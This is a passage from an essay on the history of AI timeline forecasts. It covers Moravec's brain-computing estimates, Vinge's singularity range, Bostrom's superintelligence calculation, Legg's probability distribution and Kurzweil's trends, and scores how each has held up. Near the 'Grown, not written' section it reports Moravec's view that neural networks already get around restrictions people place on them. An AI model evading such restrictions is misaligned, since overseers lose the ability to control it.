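In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg, writing alongside Hanson (1998), questioned this assumption because the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but a smaller ratio makes that figure 10 to 100 times too large. His other estimate, based on signals passing between groups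 of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's.

Moravec answered that volume was a better guide because two small neurons can evolve as easily as one large one and use the same amount of material and energy. He admitted that his estimate could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have made its circuits unusually efficient or may have kept better ones from evolving.

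Moravec thought computer chess supported his figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's power at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, an efficiency of one-third would have fitted his estimate just as well.

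Moravec found better evidence in robots. A program running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow complicated gray patches, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. This link between computing power and ability also suggested why the field had progressed slowly. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers moved from a few expensive shared machines to many cheap ones, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. It then began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. On this account, the failures that Dreyfus described are weak evidence of what computers can do, because researchers had spent thirty years working with the computing power of an insect.

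### What an error in the estimate costs

A forecast of this kind can be roughly right even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is very poor. If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of *k* makes the predicted date too early by *d* × log₂ *k* years. A tenfold underestimate is 3.3 doublings, or about five years when the doubling time is 18 months.

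| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |

Sandberg's comments imply figures from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a ten-thousandfold range. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it crosses that range in only twenty years, so a forecaster who knew very little about the brain could still name roughly the right generation.

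The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec reported that the doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about one year in the late 1990s. Going from 500 MIPS to 100 million takes 17.6 doublings. Starting in 1998, these would be complete in 2016 if each took one year, in 2024 if each took 18 months and in 2033 if each took two years. Changing the doubling time by six months therefore moves the date by almost nine years.

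Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he put it at about 1 trillion operations a second in 1974. He raised it to 10 trillion for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and to 100 trillion for *Robot*, the book he was finishing in 1998. The last increase came from comparing the brain and the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

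| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Who would pay for the machine | Date for humanlike performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | a crash program, for billions of dollars | in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a laboratory, for millions | in about twenty years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a personal computer buyer | in about forty years |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a personal computer buyer, for $1,000 | in about forty years |

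The change in price explains most of the delay. A billion dollars is a million times $1,000, and a millionfold fall in price takes about 20 halvings, or thirty years at 18 months each. The hundredfold rise in the brain estimate adds another ten years. Together they account for the forty years between the mid-1980s, when Moravec first hoped to have the hardware, and about 2025, the date in his last forecast.

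By 1998, the largest supercomputers could do a few trillion operations a second. This exceeded the level Moravec had considered human in the 1970s, but the machines showed no sign of human intelligence. He had reasons for raising his estimate that did not depend on this failure. Still, the premise that enough hardware leads to intelligence is very hard to test if the forecaster raises the threshold as machines reach it.

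### 2010 or 2028?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Critics have read this as a forecast of human-level AI by 2010, which would make it a clear failure. His defenders say he meant 2028, or some time between 2010 and 2030.

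The later of the two dates in *Mind Children* is the right one to use, although both are for hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) summarized that book's forecast as humanlike performance in personal computers in forty years. (He gave the price there as $10,000, but at an 18-month doubling time the price difference amounts to only five years.) He also explained in 1998 that a sufficiently powerful supercomputer would not produce human-level AI at once, because scientists needed such machines for physical simulations and nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when so many people were available.

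The critics' reading is understandable, because Moravec did not carefully separate the date of the hardware from the date of the intelligence. In the late 1970s, he predicted that multimillion-dollar computers would reach human competence within twenty years, and that forecast failed. In April 1998, he told another commentator that he was content to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". But he also gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellect, and that date appears in the headline of a 1995 interview preserved by Elon University.

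In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer noted that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were, and asked whether AI would be like fusion power. Moravec replied that he had raised his estimate of the computing power required to the top of the range in *Mind Children* and cut the acceptable price from $10,000 to $1,000. Even so, computers had improved so quickly that the date for sufficient hardware had moved from 2030 to about 2025.

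In 1998, Moravec expected four generations of robots, like a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person, with ten years for each. He thought the later steps would probably go faster, since evolution had taken about half as long for each as for the one before, and that energetic developers might finish in less than thirty years. This was an important change to his method, which had assumed that software would soon follow hardware. He now expected the hardware in about 2025 and the intelligence between the late 2020s and 2040, a delay of up to fifteen years.

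Nobody had built human-level AI by 2020, so that remark was too optimistic. The other two dates, 2028 and 2040, are still in the future. If "humanlike" means only intellectual work, the 1988 forecast of 2028 already looks nearly right, since the AI of 2026 does much of that work at least as well as experts. But Moravec usually meant a machine that could also see, move and handle objects as people do, and by that standard 2028 will probably be too early.

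### The hardware curve since 1988

The supercomputer half of the 1988 forecast came true years early. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. The fastest supercomputers passed 1,000 trillion in 2008 and a million trillion in 2022. The 2022 figure is ten thousand times Moravec's highest estimate for a brain.

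The personal computer half also came true early, if graphics cards count. In 2017, Nvidia sold a $699 card, the GTX 1080 Ti, rated at about 11 trillion operations a second. Moravec's 1998 forecast, for 2025, was more demanding, but Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached about 105 trillion in January of that year. Its list price was $1,999, close to $1,000 in 1998 money. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list prepared for an interviewer, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) called the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate".

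Graphics cards are a generous test, though, because they reach these speeds only when doing very many similar calculations at once, while Moravec's figure was for a general-purpose computer. A home computer's main processor with sixteen cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, runs at 320,000 MIPS, about 300 times slower than Moravec's figure. Moravec made the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and only about 1,000 for anything else.

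In the 1998 commentary, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested that cheap reprogrammable chips might give an ordinary computer Deep Blue's power for many other tasks. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helped, citing graphics hardware, but he thought the advantage might be "fleeting". Graphics processors instead became the standard equipment of AI research. They suit neural networks, which mostly need the same simple arithmetic done many times in parallel.

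Moravec's forecast for memory was much worse than his forecast for speed. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and his estimate that the brain's connections stored about 100 million megabytes fitted that ratio. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain. Its speed reached his target on time because chip designers abandoned the ratio, which he had expected them to keep.

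Growth in price-performance has also slowed. Between the two Nvidia cards, operations per dollar rose about threefold in nearly eight years, which implies a doubling time of more than four years at list prices. Two products give only a crude trend, and AI chips have gained more than this by using less precise arithmetic. But the doubling time has lengthened, whereas Moravec suspected in 1998 that it would get even shorter. His date held up because earlier growth had been fast enough to offset the slowdown.

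It is harder to say whether cheap hardware made the AI of the 2020s possible. Moravec's target was the computing power needed to run a humanlike machine. Before running their models, the companies that built the strongest ones used far more computing to train them, on machines that cost far more than the $20 million he thought nobody would spare. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots and then copy the results into every machine. But he expected investors to wait for cheap computing. They did not, and what happened was closer to the billion-dollar project he had given up on by 1980 as politically hopeless.

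### Whose computer sets the pace?

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out a gap in Moravec's argument. If progress in AI depends on the power of a typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? If it depends on the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that this maximum had also stayed flat from 1960 to 1990, but he had given figures only for ordinary machines.

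Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer. Some laboratories did own a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors, but when he tried to run his robot program on one in 1992, slow communication between the processors limited it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He calculated that taking the equipment from 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1% would multiply each researcher's computer power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of growth. But he thought the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%.

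Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, progress would speed up even if funding fell to a tenth and the number of researchers to a hundredth, because each researcher would have ten times as much money. Moravec then conceded that in extreme cases something other than computing power would limit progress, and he built a small model to show where this would happen. It assumed 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS computers, a target of 100 million MIPS, and computing prices that halved each year.

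| Researchers kept | Year when each has enough computing power |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 |
| 125 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 |

Moravec did not believe the last row. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many discoveries depend on luck and so require many attempts. Hanson replied that the model needed a rule for how researchers and computers together produce discoveries. Without one, and assuming that large numbers of workers caused no inefficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap.

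This exchange exposed the main weakness in compute extrapolation. Moravec had measured one ingredient of progress carefully and assumed that the others would keep up. His answer to the original question was essentially that typical machines had determined the pace of progress so far. That answer has some merit, since a small university group used cheap gaming cards to show the strength of large neural networks in 2012. Since then, the most powerful machines have mattered more, and the companies that own them have built the leading models.

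Hanson also asked about knowledge. Moravec's examples of progress that tracked hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they knew computing power was the limit there, and worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was the program's knowledge. Moravec agreed that intelligence needed "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed, but he never showed that faster computers would supply it. He hoped a commercial robot industry would gather the data. Language models got most of their data from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons.

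Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. It had promised machines that would make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though its brain is only 1,000 times smaller, whereas AI was short of computing power by a factor of 100 million. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, but Duch had argued only that it was not sufficient.

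### Robots and Moravec's paradox

Moravec's worst forecasts were about robotics, his own field. In the 1998 preface, he admitted that he had been wrong in *Mind Children* to expect useful household robots within a few years, then joked "this time for sure!" and set out a new schedule. He now expected factory vehicles to navigate unmapped areas by about 2000, small vacuuming robots to reach the mass market by 2005, and more capable "universal" robots to follow by 2010. In *Rise of the Robots*, published the next year, he predicted that by 2010 human-sized robots would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage.

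Robot vacuum cleaners arrived on time, with the Roomba going on sale in 2002, although early models navigated mostly by bumping into things. The general household robot is late. In February 2026, Fortune described a $20,000 humanoid that could unload a dishwasher and water plants but still needed help. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots have trouble untangling cables and chopping vegetables. The lizard stage is therefore at least sixteen years late, though the human stage may come early, at least for intellectual work.

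This order agrees with Moravec's best-known idea, though it would surprise anyone who took the four generations literally. "Moravec's paradox" is the observation that many things people find hard, such as chess, are easy for computers, while things almost anyone can do, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for them. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* explains this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it, though this was hard to see before there were computers to compare them with.

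In 1998, Moravec illustrated the idea with a landscape slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands that had flooded long before. Chess and theorem proving were foothills where the water was rising, and the peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) warned that people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport even if computers automated most information work.

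This has done well as a forecast of which jobs would go last. AI can now prove important theorems, while people still do most plumbing. The details fit less well. Conversation was part of the highest terrain, but language models became good at it before they could do research mathematics. Neural networks also learned to recognize objects and speech, which are old and largely unconscious abilities, years before they could reason well about unfamiliar problems. A simple ranking by evolutionary age would have predicted the opposite order in both cases.

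Another criticism is that the paradox depends on which tasks people choose to compare. Multiplying small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting the stock market is hard for both, but nobody cites these examples because they aren't paradoxical. To show a general pattern, someone would need to choose tasks without knowing how hard they are for people or computers, and then compare the two. Moravec drew his examples from his experience with robots, which is a good way to form hypotheses but doesn't give a representative sample of tasks.

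A shortage of training data could also explain the delay in robotics. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning, but very little of what their hands do is recorded in a form that a machine can learn from. If missing data is the main problem, robots could improve quickly once companies record enough movements or simulate them well enough. If physical skill needs far more computing than thought does, as Moravec believed, data alone will help less. Both explanations predict the clumsy robots of 2026, so that clumsiness isn't evidence for one over the other.

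Gwern asked whether the success of language models without bodies refutes the idea that human-level intelligence requires a body. Their success does refute Moravec's recommendation to develop robots in stages, from lizard-level to human-level intelligence. It is less clear whether he thought a body was strictly necessary. His arguments in 1998 were mostly practical. He argued that a robot industry would have stronger commercial reasons to solve the hard parts of a problem, because computer users could handle those parts themselves, while robots had to work without that help.

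### Grown, not written

Moravec stopped publishing and speaking a few years after *Robot* and spent his time on Seegrid, his industrial robot company. In April 2026, aged 77 and retired with a muscle disease, he let a reporter from *New York* magazine visit him. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he thought AI was broadly on track and the rest would not take long. He also said his robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected in the 1980s.

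Moravec admitted to one large mistake, which was expecting engineers to build an advanced AI out of modules designed for particular abilities, with rules about what it could and could not do. Neural networks instead develop most of their abilities during training. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec thought Hinton was copying the outward form of a brain without understanding how it worked. Moravec was astonished when the approach produced ChatGPT.

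His papers from the 1990s confirm this account. In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that for robots, more specialized ways of organizing control and learning seemed "much superior" to neural nets. He expected learning to become more important as computers grew, and by 1998 he had noticed that most of the content of large robot programs already came from examples. But he still imagined programmers designing the structure that held this content.

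The mistake mattered more for his picture of the future than for his dates. In *Mind Children*, he imagined people deciding every detail of their robots' goals and then retiring comfortably while the robots took over the work. Huxiu reports that he no longer expects such control to work, because neural networks already get around the restrictions people place on them.

Moravec was wrong about which method would turn computing power into intelligence, but this barely affected his dates, because his argument required only that some method would. This was partly luck, and when the interviewer credited him with foresight, Moravec answered that sometimes a person just gets lucky. If the successful method had been the kind of compact program McCarthy had in mind, human-level AI could have arrived on far weaker machines, and the retina calculation would not have helped him predict when.

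## Vinge, Bostrom and Legg, 1983 to 2011: forecasts given as ranges

Small changes in the assumed doubling time shifted Moravec's hardware date by years, so giving a single year made his method look more precise than it was. Vernor Vinge, Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg used similar arithmetic but gave ranges. Bostrom, a philosopher, later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, and Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

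### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and, according to his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, published science fiction from 1965. In January 1983, he wrote in a short column for *Omni* magazine that once humans created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a kind of singularity, as hard to see into as the center of a black hole. His best-known forecast dates come from a talk he gave ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

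In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Someone might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a very steady rate for decades, and he based his forecast mainly on that trend. In the version he annotated in 2003, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also needed better hardware, though indirectly.

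Vinge considered the number of routes a further reason for confidence. Having four routes protects the forecast against the failure of any one research program, but a halt in hardware progress would have delayed them all.

Vinge first wrote that superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years. He then mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. A deadline of "thirty years from now" moves each time somebody repeats it, so Vinge added calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The 2013 reprint still has the phrase about the next thirty years, which a new reader could take to mean 2043. Quiggin made a complaint like Platt's in October 2026, writing in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away.

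Vinge did not explain how he chose 2005 and 2030, but he may have relied on Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. He wrote that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted this estimate, which gives a range of 2002 to 2032, almost the same as his own range for superhuman intelligence. But he also expected the software to take many false starts. He thought self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, so by his own reasoning his range should have been later than the one for hardware.

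A minority at the workshop thought single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about fifty years at 18 months each. Vinge thought the singularity might never happen in this case, because chips would become too complex to design and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, though it did not level off then.

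By 2003 he considered software the strongest reason for doubt, because people might have all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organize it. He suggested, half seriously, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so that each thousandfold improvement in computers would add no more than the last one. He recommended watching large software projects and the use of biological ideas in massively parallel systems. The second was good advice, since neural networks running on parallel processors produced the AI of the 2020s.

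Vinge was less successful in choosing among his four routes. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. But computers learned to write, program and prove theorems while brain implants were still experimental aids for a few patients.

### Has the deadline passed?

| Vinge's wording | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
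|---|---|---|
| The "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | probably failed, though "means" is vague |
| Superhuman intelligence created within thirty years | 2023 | failed |
| Surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | right about 2005, still open for 2030 |

The online archive Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed predictions about AI, quotes only the first version and marks Vinge wrong as of 2023. It also faults him because the human era had not ended, though he had expected that only "shortly after" the means existed. The range is a fairer basis for grading him. Vinge wrote it to remove the ambiguity in the first version, and in 2003 he said it was still reasonable.

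The missed date of 2023 should still count against Vinge. Suppose his "surprised" meant a 5% chance of an earlier date and a 5% chance of a later one, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 through 2030. The chance of superhuman intelligence by the end of 2023 would then be 5% + 90% × 19/26, or about 71%. A failed 71% forecast has a Brier score of 0.50, twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get (lower is better). However, even a well-calibrated forecaster's 71% predictions fail 29% of the time.

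Under the same assumptions, if superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026, the last four years of Vinge's range hold about 14 percentage points of the original probability and the years after 2030 hold 5. Anyone who still accepts the range should therefore think superhuman intelligence about 73% likely to arrive by the end of 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

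A few people might say it has already arrived, because in November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results within ten days. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes this as crossing a threshold but not yet as a post-human singularity, since people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. On a generous reading, this is Vinge's third route, because a mathematician working with AI can now do things that no mathematician could do alone. But Vinge wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not think the singularity had happened, so he evidently meant something much stronger.

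His 2003 notes also make his forecast harder to grade. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or even more than a century. A hard takeoff would have a clear date, but judges could argue for years about whether a soft one fell within his range.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century. To meet his definition, an intellect must be far ahead of the cleverest people at almost everything, which for him included wisdom and social ability as well as original science. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects. (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific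 community.)

He made two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower one, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was Moravec's estimate from the retina. For the higher one, Bostrom assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 × 10¹². Bostrom calculated when such machines would reach each level.

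| Operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | When the fastest machine got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 | 2018 |

Both hardware forecasts were correct. The second is more impressive, partly because Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful as the best supercomputers.

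On software, Bostrom argued that people could copy the brain's general way of learning without copying the whole brain. The cortex looks much the same everywhere, and one part can often take over the work of another. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Human intelligence also evolved too quickly to have much specific knowledge built in. Bostrom concluded that the brain might need only two or three learning rules and a fairly simple initial structure, and that cameras and microphones could supply the rest. He estimated that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012, but called this "a wild guess".

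A large neural network won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, the date Bostrom had given, but the match owes a lot to luck. The network's designers trained it by backpropagation, which works backward from each error to adjust the connections that contributed to it. Bostrom had said that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, and he expected the solution to come from rules closer to those of the brain. He was right that a few general learning rules could do a great deal, but wrong about which rule would work and who would find it.

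Bostrom's range also left out his uncertainty about the software. He calculated twenty years of spread for the hardware, all of it from the brain estimate and the doubling time. He guessed a single year for the software, though he knew far less about it.

Like Good, Bostrom expected AIs to help build better AIs, so he thought superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Even without new software, faster processors would make the same AI think faster. Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another, whereas every human has to learn it again. Developers now copy trained models routinely. However, none of these arguments can be used to predict when the first human-level machine will be built.

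In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. *Boys Who Cried AI* lists the forecast as open until 2033. If superintelligence arrives by then, the paper will look prophetic, but Bostrom's own probability will have been too low. Otherwise, he will have been on the right side of 50%. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level AI might well appear within half a century, which was a later deadline for a less demanding event.

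### Legg's probability distribution

For about ten years, Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. In December 2009, while a researcher at University College London, he tried to make the forecast more precise in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He still thought 2025 was the most likely single year, but his probability-weighted average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

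His forecast had three parts:

- He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to remain the main obstacle, though more of it would help people find good algorithms and let them use inefficient ones.
- Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards.
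- Nobody understood the cortex, and he doubted that neuroscientists would be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would produce a substitute within ten.

Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, two years later than Legg predicted. His guess about the cortex was better. The methods he named, such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, mostly went out of use. But machine learning did produce the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within his ten years. Researchers at Google published it in 2017. Unlike the optimists of the 1960s, Legg had a list of what was missing and some idea of how long each item would take.

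Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected to the 90%. He pointed out that other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience disagreed, so Legg needed to explain why such a narrow range was right and they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. When Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert at MIT who strongly disagreed, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to contribute much. This doesn't really answer Shulman, because an expert can be wrong about which field will succeed and still be right that 90% is too confident.

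Legg also made shorter-term forecasts. In *The Teenies*, a post about the 2010s, he expected more and better-funded projects to build general AI, especially from 2015, and expected their systems to remain nowhere near human level. Both forecasts were right. OpenAI, for example, started in December 2015. He was wrong to expect a collapse in the market for graphics cards, the chips on which neural networks would soon depend, and he softened that forecast in January 2010 after readers criticized it. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By 2019 researchers had separate systems for each of these skills. The nearest thing to a single system with all of them, DeepMind's Gato, came in 2022.

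By 2011 Legg's range had become wider, or at least less clear. In an interview that year he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of the year he said his forecast was unchanged, but described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side) that peaked at 2025 and averaged 2028. Measured from the end of 2011, such a curve reaches 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036. The two versions therefore differ by about one year at the 50% mark and fourteen years at the 90% mark.

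The archive Boys Who Cried AI notes that Legg gave a distribution and not a single date, but it still lists 2018 as his predicted date and marks him wrong because human-level AI had not arrived by then. That year was at the early end of his distribution, and he gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then, so its absence does not show that his forecast was wrong.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* describes an interview in which Legg repeated his even odds for 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later applied this forecast to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies,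 to follow three to six years later. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that by September 2026 Legg's company was describing AGI as close.

"Minimal AGI" may be what Legg meant by "roughly human level" in 2009, or it may be an easier target. Both 2025 and 2028 look like very good forecasts if human-level AI is defined leniently. Under a strict definition, the forecast is unresolved, and his original range runs until 2036. Legg also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, skeptics would deny it. Many people deny it now, but they would also do so if it had not arrived, so he gets no credit for this prediction.

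### How much credit a range deserves

A range is wrong if the event comes before it starts or after it ends. In practice the early limit has been easy to get right, because human-level AI did not appear for decades and anyone who said "not yet" was correct. Vinge therefore deserves only a little credit for ruling out the years before 2005. Still, his range was clearly better than Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000.

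A score for ranges has to penalize width, because otherwise the best strategy would be to say "some time in the next thousand years". The interval score, a standard measure, does this. For a 90% range, it equals the width in years plus 20 for every year by which the event falls outside the range, and lower is better. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's 2009 range scores 18, while a 90% range of 2018 to 2050 would score 32. If it arrives in 2040, four years after Legg's range ends, his range scores 18 + 20 × 4 = 98 and the wider one still scores 32.

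| Forecast | Event | Range | Width in years | Longest wait ÷ shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 20 | 2.4 |
| McCarthy, 1977 | human-level AI | 1982–2477 | 495 | 100 |
| Vinge, 1993 | superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | hardware equal to a brain | 2004–2024 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Legg, 2009 | human-level AI | 2018–2036 | 18 | 3.0 |
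| Legg, 2011 | human-level AI | 2018–2050 | 32 | 5.6 |

The last column adjusts for distant events being harder to date. Vinge's range is seven years wider than Legg's first one, but Vinge was looking further ahead, and both men in effect claimed to know the waiting time to within a factor of three. Legg's 2011 range is more cautious than it looks beside the others, because he gave it only an 80% probability.

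If Good's and McCarthy's ranges are also scored as 90% ranges, they do about equally badly. Good's range missed by at least 23 years, so its interval score is at least 20 + 20 × 23 = 480. McCarthy's range will almost certainly turn out to contain the date, but it is so wide that it scores 495.

The *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, summarized Armstrong and Sotala's study of past forecasts and gave the usual advice of the time, which was that people should widen their confidence intervals because they did not really know when human-level AI would come. That was sensible advice for most forecasters, but Legg's narrow range has done better than a wider one would have, at least on a lenient reading. It is only one range, though, and he then spent years helping to build what he had forecast. The three men's forecasts are also not three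 independent successes, because Vinge and Bostrom both relied on Moravec's estimates of the brain, and all three expected computers to keep improving at much the same rate.

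## Kurzweil, 1990 to 2005: exponential trends and a fixed date

Ray Kurzweil started with a range and later replaced it with a single year, the reverse of what Legg did. In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he expected computers to pass the test beyond reasonable dispute "sometime between 2020 and 2070". By 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had settled on 2029, sixteen years before the midpoint of that range. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, added 2045 as the date of the singularity. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted", and his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept both dates.

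Kurzweil wanted dates for a practical reason. In *The Power of Ideas*, the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing. He began collecting data on technology so that he could design products for the computers that would exist when he finished them.

### A trend and a law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moravec had used the same kind of data and had also noticed that the doubling time was shrinking.

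Kurzweil called his explanation for the trend the law of accelerating returns. His Scientific American article *merging of mind and machine* attributes the trend to "a fundamental attribute of any evolutionary process". Each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress speeds up, and success attracts money, which speeds it up further. Any one technique eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another. He counted five that computing had already been through: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

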